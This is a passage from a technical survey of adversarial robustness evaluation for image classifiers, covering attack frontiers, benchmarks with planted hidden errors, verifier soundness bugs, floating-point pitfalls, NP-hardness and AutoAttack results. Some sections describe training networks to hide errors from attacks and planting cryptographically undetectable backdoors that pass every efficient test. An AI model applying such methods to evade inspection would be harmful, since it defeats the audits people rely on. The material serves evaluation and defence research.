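For networks of practical size, an evaluator can usually compare attacks only with each other. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) systematically compare a large pool of attacks that each look for the closest adversarial example. They keep the shortest distance found for each image and call the resulting curve of accuracy against ε the attack frontier. They score any attack, or small set of attacks, by how close it comes to that frontier. On 13 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their selected sets of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack in most cases.

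The score is useful for choosing which attacks to run, but a perfect score of 1 means only that no other attack in the pool did better. If every attack in the pool started at the original input and followed the slopes of the ten-input network, each would score 1 while overstating the true distance of 0.4 by 150%.

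## Planted adversarial examples that attacks miss and some verifiers wrongly rule out

Another way to find out what attacks miss is to train a network to make an error at a known point and then attack it. Zimmermann and colleagues planted errors that a competent attack should find, to catch weak attacks. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) planted errors that strong attacks would miss, to test verifiers. A verifier must be wrong if it returns "robust" for an input with a known adversarial example.

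### Training a network to hide an error

Each network learns an artificial task, classifying 20 random points into two classes. The points have 10, 25 or 75 coordinates between −1 and 1, and their labels are random. Each point has a perturbation ball with ε = 0.2 or 0.5, and the balls don't overlap. For half the points, Zhou and colleagues picked a random target that the network has to misclassify. The target is near a corner of the ball, where every coordinate differs from the original by at least 98% of ε.

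The training loss is the sum of two terms. One penalizes the network until the wrong class leads by 0.01 at the target. The other trains the network to resist PGD attacks on all 20 points. These aims conflict, and correcting errors at the latest attack points tended to bring back errors that earlier corrections had removed. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the attack points from the last 300 passes through the data, not just the newest ones.

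Both details mattered. In four test settings with ten targets per network, the full recipe kept an average of 5.8 to 10 errors hidden. Without the 0.01 limit on the lead, the average was at most 1.2. When training used only the newest attack points, no error stayed hidden in any of the 20 runs.

A network with one input shows what a hidden error can look like. Let the original input be x = 0, let ε = 0.5, and let the margin be

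m(x) = 1 − 1010·[ ReLU(x − 0.489) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.49) + ReLU(x − 0.491) ]

The margin is 1 everywhere except in a notch between 0.489 and 0.491, where it drops to −0.01 and rises again. The network errs only within 0.00001 of x = 0.49. A random start lands in the notch 0.2% of the time, and PGD then jumps out unless its steps are tiny. With 25 inputs, combined by taking the maximum of 25 copies as in the first section, the chance of starting inside the notch in every input is about 3 in 10⁶⁸. An exact solver treats the notch as two more linear pieces, and their width hardly matters.

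### Five million steps per input

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks of nine designs, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. The networks misclassified all 260 planted examples. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every ball with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded a planted example if any attack found an error in its ball, which left 206.

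On ten of the networks, the attacks missed all ten planted adversarial examples and found none around the other ten inputs. These networks therefore had 100% accuracy under attack, although their robust accuracy was at most 50%. The attacks failed on 79% of the balls known to contain an adversarial example, so a failed attack is very weak evidence of robustness on networks like these.

On two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how far each planted example was from the nearest input that the network classified correctly. The mean distance was 0.00026 for a convolutional network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 for a transformer with ε = 0.2, or about 0.05% and 0.4% of ε. They used PGD to find these inputs, so the true distances could be smaller.

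If the errors filled a cube that extended 0.00026 from the planted point in each of the convolutional network's 25 input dimensions, they would take up about one part in 10⁸² of the ball. The real region could be much larger, because the measurement gives only the distance to its nearest edge, and the region may extend much further in other directions. The basin of attraction can be larger still, as it was on the ten-input network. By the 3/N rule, 1,000 failed restarts rule out only basins larger than about 0.3% of the ball.

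### Hidden errors that nobody planted

SoundnessBench proves that errors can be this hard for attacks to find, but not that ordinary training produces such errors. Exact verifiers have found unplanted errors that PGD missed, but the attacks in those comparisons were far weaker than 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. Many of the missed errors also lay just inside the surface of the ball, so they may be part of a much larger region of errors that is mostly outside the ball, rather than a tiny isolated pocket.

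The training runs that used only the newest attack points suggest that tiny pockets of error don't form easily. A term in the loss pushed the networks to misclassify 200 targets, but no error stayed hidden when the rest of the training was ordinary adversarial training. These networks learned only 20 random points each, however, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers. More errors also stayed hidden when training dealt more thoroughly with the errors PGD could find, which makes the result less reassuring.

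*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on unplanted errors, from an annual contest for verifiers. One of the contest's tests has 200 cases, each pairing a CIFAR-10 image with one of two small vision transformers, at ε = 1/255. The team that proposed the test had removed cases in which PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps found an error, as well as cases that a simple proof method could settle. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 125 of the 200 cases robust, and no verifier found an error in any of the 200.

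If the proofs are sound, PGD failed in at least 62% of these cases because there was no adversarial example to find. The other 75 cases could still contain undetected adversarial examples, and so could the same networks at larger radii, since 1/255 is very small.

Settling the question would require running an exact verifier to completion on ordinarily trained networks, at each collected input where attacks as strong as Zhou and colleagues' fail. If the verifier proved nearly all of these inputs robust, hidden pockets would be rare in networks of that kind. If it found errors, researchers could then measure the distance from each error to the nearest correctly classified input and count how often attacks that start close to the errors succeed.

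### False proofs on the planted examples

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 planted examples, with 100 seconds for each. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, use bound propagation, which resembles interval arithmetic but keeps track of shared inputs by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input. Both split the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose. The other two were PyRAT and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. They tested the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou.

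A correct verifier can only find an adversarial example in these balls or give up. On most of the designs, the verifiers found few of the planted examples or none. On five networks, however, some of them returned "verified":

| Network | Planted examples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 6 or 9 | 3 or 9 | 0 |
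| Tanh units, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last three columns count false proofs. Where there are two figures, the lower one is for splitting the ball and the higher one for splitting on the network's units. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers.

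An average-pooling layer slides a window over a grid of values and outputs the mean of each window. The stride is how far the window moves each time. For a row of six values and a window of three, a stride of three gives two means, one for each half of the row. A stride of one gives four means from overlapping windows.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. Its code assumed that the stride always equals the width of the window, and it gave no warning when this was false. In effect, the two verifiers computed bounds for a layer that wasn't in the network. Zhou and colleagues sent the failing cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers now use the corrected version.

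Before the fix, an evaluator who compared these two verifiers would often have seen them agree, because both relied on the same faulty code. Attacking the "verified" inputs would not have exposed the bug either, since strong attacks had already failed on all of them.

The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown. Its developers suspect a problem in how it uses the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, a commercial solver. In the 2023 contest, Marabou reported that it had verified every case in the transformer test described above, but this result later turned out to be unsound. The contest could not detect this at the time because no verifier had found an error in any of the cases.

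A verifier can pass SoundnessBench and still have bugs. To find out how large a bug has to be for the benchmark to catch it, Zhou and colleagues made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use a smaller ball and narrower bounds than they should. On four networks, the first false proof appeared only when they had shrunk both by 26% to 50%. When they instead made the verifiers skip a random share of the subproblems, the share had to reach 38% to 45%. With a smaller bug, the bounds were probably still too loose to prove anything about these inputs.

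### A scoring dispute in the 2025 contest

The 2025 contest included a version of SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed. Each of its 50 cases contained an adversarial example. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 and wrongly verified 12 cases as robust, while the verifier CORA found none and wrongly verified 18.

A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organizers counted a proof as wrong only if another verifier had submitted an adversarial example that still caused an error when they ran it on their own machine, rather than checking the proof against the known answer. Kaulen and colleagues give the scores under two versions of this rule. All 30 false proofs counted as correct when an example had to violate the property exactly, but as wrong with a tolerance of 0.000001, which lowered NeuralSAT's score on this test from 420 to −1,500.

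The two rules gave different results because computers round numbers, and different hardware can round differently, so an input can produce an error on the machine that found it but not on the machine that checks it. The rules can also disagree where no error was planted. In a test on images of indoor scenes, two of PyRAT's proofs counted as correct under the exact rule and wrong under the tolerant one.

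The organizers changed the rule for 2026, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An adversarial example now overturns a proof only if it causes an error, with no tolerance, in a fixed version of the contest's software. If it only comes within 0.0001 of causing one, the verifier that found it still earns its points, but the proof stands too. Two verifiers can therefore score for opposite answers to the same question. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the software version makes borderline results reproducible but not independent of the implementation.

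They also hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Users would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier. But the checker would still have to read the network correctly, and one that made the same assumption about average pooling would have accepted the same false proofs.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

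An exact solver proves that the one-input network from the first section is robust at every radius below 0.4. At a radius of 0.39999999, the lowest margin is 0.00000006. That is about the size of one rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, so a computer could calculate the margin as zero. The proof is correct for the network's formula but doesn't cover rounding errors in the program that evaluates it.

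Jia and Rinard used such differences to get false proofs from the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, and they got false proofs from a second verifier too. They concluded that users who want sound results have few options, especially if they run the network with software built for speed.

Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited the verifier's own rounding by designing networks that cause numerical errors in the optimization software that some verifiers use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) repeated this attack in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The attack fooled three verifiers that use such software, but none of those that relied on bound propagation. A verifier that uses bound propagation can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the interval always contains the exact value.

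Szász and colleagues then showed that a verifier's bounds can contain the exact value of a sum while a particular machine computes a value outside them. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because the computer can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. Reordering the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order of additions in a network depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once, and it can even vary from run to run.

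One test used an MNIST network deliberately altered so that its predictions depended on numerical precision or on the order of addition. A version of this network had 98.11% accuracy when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11% when the same processor handled one at a time.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on five such networks and 100 test images. Every configuration missed the change that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order. All of them caught the easiest of the three, and four caught the one in between. Szász and colleagues attributed those four successes to luck, because they had proved that the methods give no guarantee here.

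The hardest change never took effect in any of the eight computing environments tested, so missing it is a failure only for machines that might exist. More importantly, the attacker must control the network's weights and know something about the machine that will run it. In a network nobody has tampered with, rounding usually changes the scores very little, which matters only if the margin is close to zero. But someone who downloads a network from a stranger can't assume this, and a certificate from any of these verifiers would not rule out tampering.

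Szász and colleagues describe what a verifier would need to solve this problem, but they did not build one. If the program always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier can use that order with the same precision and rounding, and its bounds then cover what the program computes. If the order varies, the verifier has to allow for every possible order, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the proof would still be about the formula rather than the program's computation. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit.

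A simpler safeguard is to prove that the margin stays above the largest possible rounding error, not just above zero. This works if there is a known bound on that error for the deployed program. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certificates for networks that run in rounded arithmetic.

Another option is to verify the program's code with general software verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested this approach. On single layers, the average verifier gave the correct verdict in 42% of cases and the wrong one in 4%. On mathematical functions such as those that networks call, it was correct in 16% of cases and wrong in 14%. For whole networks, the share solved fell below 10%, and the tools reached their limit at networks with 64 to 512 units, which are much smaller than most image classifiers.

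### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies only to a particular model and a ball of inputs with a stated radius and norm, and it holds only if the verifier is correct. A full description of the model includes the precision, the software and, where it matters, the order of addition. Most certificates omit these details and treat the network as a formula over the real numbers.

Anyone can challenge a certificate by attacking the "verified" input on the deployed machine. A single misclassification refutes the certificate if its margin is too far below zero to be explained by rounding. A failed attack adds little support for the certificate, because attacks can also fail on inputs that a verifier has wrongly certified, as happened on the average-pooling networks.

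Still, a false certificate has a cause that developers can look for and often fix, such as a wrong assumption about a pooling layer or a missing allowance for rounding. PGD, by contrast, was working as designed when it missed the 206 planted examples. It followed the gradient from 1,000 starting points in each ball, and none of those paths led to a misclassified input.

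## Networks whose adversarial examples are hard to compute

Exact solvers find an adversarial example whenever one exists, but they can take far too long. Attacks such as PGD are fast but miss some adversarial examples. If a fast attack always found an adversarial example when one existed, its failure would prove robustness. Nobody has found such an attack that works for all ReLU networks, and its existence would imply that P = NP, which most researchers consider unlikely.

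### P, NP and 3-SAT

Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, a completed sudoku grid is quick to check, even though filling in a large one can be slow. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but no one has proved it.

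The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining at most three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The obvious method tries all 2ⁿ combinations of n variables, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

3-SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that it belongs to NP and that a computer can translate any other NP problem into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. To show that another problem is at least as hard, it is enough to translate 3-SAT into that problem. For adversarial examples, this means building a network from a 3-SAT formula.

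### A formula as a network

Take the formula

(a or b or c) and (not a or b) and (not b or c) and (not b or not c)

If b were true, the last two clauses would contradict each other, so b is false. The second clause then makes a false, and the first makes c true. The only solution is a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, writing 1 for true and 0 for false.

The network has three inputs, one per variable. The original input is (½, ½, ½) and ε = ½, so each input can take any value from 0 to 1. Three kinds of gate are enough:

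| Gate | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Not | 1 − x | 0 becomes 1, and 1 becomes 0 |
| Broken clause | ReLU(1 − p − q − r) | 1 if p, q and r are all 0; 0 if any of them is 1 |
| Undecided | U(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1) | distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1 |

For the clause "not a or b", the second gate gives ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − b), which simplifies to ReLU(a − b). The third gate is needed because the inputs are real numbers. All four clause gates output zero at the original input, (½, ½, ½), so without the third gate that point would count as a solution even though it doesn't assign true or false to the variables.

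The margin adds up all the gates and subtracts ½:

m = U(a) + U(b) + U(c) + ReLU(1 − a − b − c) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − c) + ReLU(b + c − 1) − ½

At the original input, the undecided gates contribute 1.5 and the clause gates contribute nothing, so the margin is 1 and the network is correct. At the eight corners of the ball, where every input is 0 or 1, the undecided gates output zero and the margin is the number of broken clauses minus ½. Seven corners break exactly one clause and have margin ½. The eighth, (0, 0, 1), breaks none and has margin −½, so it is an adversarial example.

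The remaining case is the points in between. If rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives values that violate some clause, then every term in that clause rounds to 0. Before rounding, those terms added up to at most the total distance that rounding moved the inputs, so the clause gate outputs at least 1 minus that distance. The undecided gates add the same distance back, so the sum is at least 1 and the margin is at least ½.

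The network therefore errs only at points that round to a solution of the formula, so anyone who finds an adversarial example can round it to get a solution. Every solution is also an adversarial example. If the formula had no solution, the network would be robust over the whole ball.

The same construction works for any formula with two or more variables. It uses a single hidden layer with one ReLU per clause and two per variable, one of which passes x through unchanged. The example therefore needs ten ReLUs. On this network, PGD with small steps succeeds from one random start in eight, because it must start in the box of points that round to (0, 0, 1). For a formula with 100 variables and one solution, all the adversarial examples lie in one box out of about 10³⁰.

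### The theorem

Katz and colleagues published the first result of this kind in 2017, with their verifier Reluplex. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified and repaired gaps in their proof. One gap was in the gate meant to keep inputs close to 0 or 1, which could also accept values in between.

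Marro and Lombardi proved that the problem stays NP-complete in the special case of adversarial attacks, where the question is whether an L∞ ball around a given input contains a point that a given ReLU classifier labels differently (Theorem 3.1). Their proof also starts from (½, …, ½) with ε = ½, but converts each coordinate to exactly 0 or 1 using very steep ramps, much like those in Goodfellow's staircase. The result extends to other norms and to attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class.

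An adversarial example is itself a certificate that a network is not robust. Deciding whether a network has no adversarial examples is coNP-complete, and no coNP-complete problem is known to have a short certificate for every yes answer. This is consistent with the experience that proofs of robustness are harder to find than adversarial examples.

A polynomial-time attack that found an adversarial example in every ball containing one would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. So would a complete verifier that always ran in polynomial time. A fast attack with random restarts that succeeded with reasonable probability on every vulnerable input would give a fast randomized algorithm for 3-SAT, which researchers consider about as unlikely as P equaling NP.

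Simplifying the networks does little to make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that with a single hidden layer, the problem is hard whatever the shape of the region to be checked, as long as the region has some volume. Keeping the number of ReLUs below a fixed limit does help, because a computer can then, in polynomial time, try every combination of "on" and "off" ReLUs and solve a linear program for each.

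Defenders face a harder problem than attackers. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding weights that make a network robust, even at a single input, belongs to a class of problems that researchers believe would remain hard for a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly.

### Worst-case networks and trained ones

The theorem shows that no fast attack works on every network unless P = NP, but it doesn't identify which networks are hard. The proof uses networks built to encode formulas, and Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that it doesn't account for how likely such networks are to arise in practice. Trained image classifiers may well be easier. The mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues rarely had to branch on one of their classifiers, although that network had been trained to make proofs easy.

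NP-completeness also does not explain the failures in the earlier sections. PGD fails on the ten-input network, but an exact solver handles it easily. A better algorithm can remove such failures on individual networks, but if P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out a fast algorithm that removes them on all networks.

NP-completeness also concerns how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A computer can solve the three-variable formula above by trying eight combinations, and there may be good methods for many large formulas too. A researcher can therefore learn very little from the theorem about whether a particular classifier is hard to attack.

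### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, 3-SAT might be solvable in far fewer than 2ⁿ steps, such as 2^√n. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c > 0, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. Researchers have used it to derive exponential lower bounds for many other problems.

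The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that breaks it, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with another, whose core an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both take about

2^( C · n · log log n / √(log n) )

steps for some constant C. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every c. But it shrinks very slowly. Leaving out C, and with logarithms to base 2, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables.

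No evaluator will notice the difference these algorithms make. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination of values on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that Anthropic's method would overtake the best existing ones only on formulas with about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. Improvements lowered the exponent to 8.6 billion.

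Attack and verification are still NP-complete, since that result doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and the new running time is far from polynomial. The new algorithms also don't automatically speed up other NP problems. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of the traveling salesman problem, where the translation into 3-SAT adds so many variables that it cancels the gain. Translating a network's arithmetic into a formula would probably have the same effect.

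The refutation does remove the support for exponential lower bounds on verification, including at least one published bound. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) studied basic questions such as whether a network's output is ever positive. A simple method is to check every region within which the network is linear. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer, this takes time of order n to the power (ℓ − 1)d, times a polynomial. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Froese and colleagues showed that, for a fixed number of layers, no method could do fundamentally better than an exponent proportional to d. The refutation leaves that conclusion unproved, though it may still be true.

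Froese and colleagues' other results stand, including NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness. W[1]-hardness makes it unlikely that any algorithm's running time could be a factor depending only on d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. This conclusion assumes that FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains that the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, but nobody has proved the converse, so the assumption could be true even if the hypothesis is false. Molter also describes a newly proposed hypothesis about finding fully connected groups in a graph, which would restore the lost bound because Froese and colleagues' proof starts from a problem of that kind.

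An older conjecture gives slightly weaker bounds. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this. The formula network above needs only two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, so by their general theorem the same limit applies to exact verification, with the number of ReLUs in place of n. If the hypothesis holds, verification takes nearly exponential time in the worst case.

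### Attackers with limited computing power

Some researchers see hardness as a form of protection. If finding an adversarial example would take longer than the age of the universe, it may not matter that one exists. Similarly, people trust encryption even though a key to the message exists, because nobody can finish trying every possible key. Mądry and colleagues made this comparison when they argued that resistance to first-order attacks would be enough in practice.

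Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020) took the idea further in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. As Marro and Lombardi describe it, the attacker has to supply a valid cryptographic signature with each input, a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Changing the input makes the old signature invalid, and forging a new one would take an infeasible amount of computation, so the model is safe from attackers with limited computing power. This guarantee requires inputs that arrive with signatures, which excludes inputs such as photographs of road signs.

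For an ordinary classifier, the comparison with cryptography is much weaker. NP-completeness means only that some instances are hard, whereas encryption has to be hard to break for nearly every key. Cryptographers also assume that no efficient algorithm can break the encryption, based on decades of failed public attempts to find one. PGD's failure on a classifier is evidence about only one algorithm, and another may do far better, as the Boundary Attack did on the PGD-trained MNIST network in the L2 norm.

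Still, security against every feasible attack may be the best guarantee available for a network too large to verify, and it would be very valuable. But it is a different claim from worst-case robustness and requires separate evidence.

### A classifier that passes every efficient test

A dishonest trainer can use the same cryptography against a customer who pays for a classifier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the trainer can deliver a classifier that seems sound under every efficient test, while keeping a secret key that lets them change the output for any input by altering that input slightly. For certain kinds of training, this holds even if the customer can inspect all the weights and the training data.

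Goldwasser and colleagues also consider an ideal training method whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. If a maker could plant such a backdoor in that method, there would be a classifier with an adversarial example for every input that no efficient algorithm could distinguish from a robust one. Every efficient attack, including those nobody has invented, would fail on the backdoored classifier just as it does on the robust one. This result is conditional, since no such ideal method exists yet.

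The result also limits verifiers. A sound verifier can never prove the second classifier robust at any input. If a fast, sound verifier often proved the first classifier robust, its output would distinguish the two, which the result rules out. Any such verifier must therefore fail to reach a verdict on the first classifier nearly all the time. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

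One way around this difficulty is to train networks so that interval arithmetic can prove them robust at many inputs. The customer can repeat the calculation. If it succeeds at an input, the maker cannot have hidden an adversarial example in the ball checked around that input, even one that could be found only with a secret key.

A guarantee against bounded attackers depends on what the attacker knows and can compute, so it can fail in three ways without any change to the classifier. An attacker may hold a key, somebody may find a better algorithm, or an attacker may get lucky. A better algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis after 27 years, although that algorithm is useless in practice. On the three-variable network, a random start lands in the right box one time in eight. Cryptographers make the chance of a lucky guess negligible by choosing long keys, but the designer of a classifier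 has no comparable control over where its errors lie.

A proof that the ball contains no adversarial example doesn't depend on how hard such examples are to compute, because there are none to find, whether with a key, an algorithm or a guess. The proof covers only the stated network and ball, and it requires a correct verifier. Some verifiers tested on SoundnessBench were incorrect. If P = NP were proved, the certificate would remain valid, but the cryptographic assumptions behind the bounded-attacker guarantee and the hidden key would fail.

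## CIFAR-10 networks of practical size: the interval between attacks and proofs

Exact verifiers determined whether each image was robust for some of the small networks in earlier sections. On the larger networks that researchers train for CIFAR-10, these verifiers run out of time on so many images that evaluators can give only an interval for robust accuracy. The lower end is certified accuracy, and the upper end is accuracy under the strongest attack.

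### AutoAttack

The upper end of the interval usually comes from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to work on any network without tuning. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail.

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with automatic step sizes | one run of 100 steps |
| APGD with the ratio loss | the same, toward one wrong class at a time, with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
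| FAB | jumps to where the boundary seems to lie, then moves back toward the original | 100 steps for each of nine classes |
| Square Attack | random changes, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

APGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found. The long early steps can take it past local maxima that trap small-step PGD, and the shorter later steps can reach narrow regions.

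Attacks on some defenses are much more effective when they target each wrong class in turn. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD with the ratio loss reduced accuracy to 48.41% when any wrong class counted as a success, and to 35.93% when it targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately.

Croce and Hein combined the attacks because each of them does badly on some network. They compared every attack with the best of the four on the same network. The largest shortfall was just under 12 percentage points for APGD with the ratio loss, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. Four CIFAR-10 defenses show how the failures differ (accuracy in percent):

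| Defense | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with unlabeled images | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 | 57.23 |
| Jacobian regularization | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

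In the first row, one attack alone caused almost all of the drop in accuracy. In the last row, the network's accuracy under FAB was 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, so FAB found no adversarial examples. That network's defense passes on only the largest signals in each layer, which disrupts the gradients, and the attack that doesn't use gradients lowered accuracy the most.

AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of 48 out of 49 defended networks, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight. On the remaining network, its result was within 0.03 points of the accuracy other researchers had obtained with 180 restarts of 200-step PGD. It also lowered all nine published results for randomized defenses, seven of them by more than 10 points.

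These corrections are large, and most of the original evaluations could have avoided them by using a better attack that already existed or was easy to build. But AutoAttack is also a fixed procedure, so a network can have adversarial examples that all four of its attacks miss. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimal test for a new defense and said it was not the ultimate attack.

### RobustBench and its corrections

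RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. In early April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at ε = 8/255 was a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. The network that Mądry's group released in 2017 scores 44.04% under attack on the same list.

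The two figures are equal or nearly equal for most entries, but several show a larger difference. Three of those entries add something to a network that is also on the list, so the effect of the addition is easy to see.

| Network | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| The top entry | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same, with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 71.07% |
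| The same, with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with extra data | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| The same, with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse flattens small variations of a network's internal signals around their average, so it hides slopes much as the staircase function in the second section does. Adding the same remedy, BPDA, to APGD lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on one network and 3.1 on the other. The neural ODE block replaces part of a network with the solution of a differential equation. The successful attack on this defense included adversarial examples made on the original network without the block.

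All three additions had seemed to raise robust accuracy, by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but under the stronger attacks all three networks scored lower than the ones they started from. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because nobody designed an attack specifically for the original networks. Under AutoAttack alone, a MeanSparse network would lead the table.

RobustBench also marks AutoAttack results that look unreliable. The neural ODE network has this warning, as does k-winners-take-all, whose robust accuracy has fallen from 18.50% to 7.40%. Neither MeanSparse network has it. Like the checks for gradient masking, the warning catches some bad figures, but its absence doesn't show that a figure is reliable.

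### The triangle relaxation and its limit

Work on the lower end starts from the linear program that integer programming uses, but without the on-off variables. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over that range. A method that gives each ReLU its own convex region therefore can't do better than this one. But most points in the triangle are not on the graph, and a linear program's solution may include them.

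Take a network with one input between −1 and 1 and the margin

m(x) = 0.25 + 1.5x − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x)

This equals 0.25 + 0.5|x|, so the margin is never below 0.25 and the network is robust. But at x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows ReLU(x) to be 0.5 while ReLU(−x) is 0, which gives a margin of −0.25. The relaxation therefore cannot prove that the network is robust, and a more accurate solver wouldn't help, because −0.25 is the exact solution of the relaxed problem.

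Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied how much this matters on trained networks. Many fast verifiers approximate the triangle with bounds that take less computation, so their weak results might have come from the approximation. Other verifiers work on the dual problem, which replaces each constraint with a penalty for violating it. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLUs and several other common units, the dual methods have the same limit. They then computed that limit by solving a linear program for every unit of every network, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

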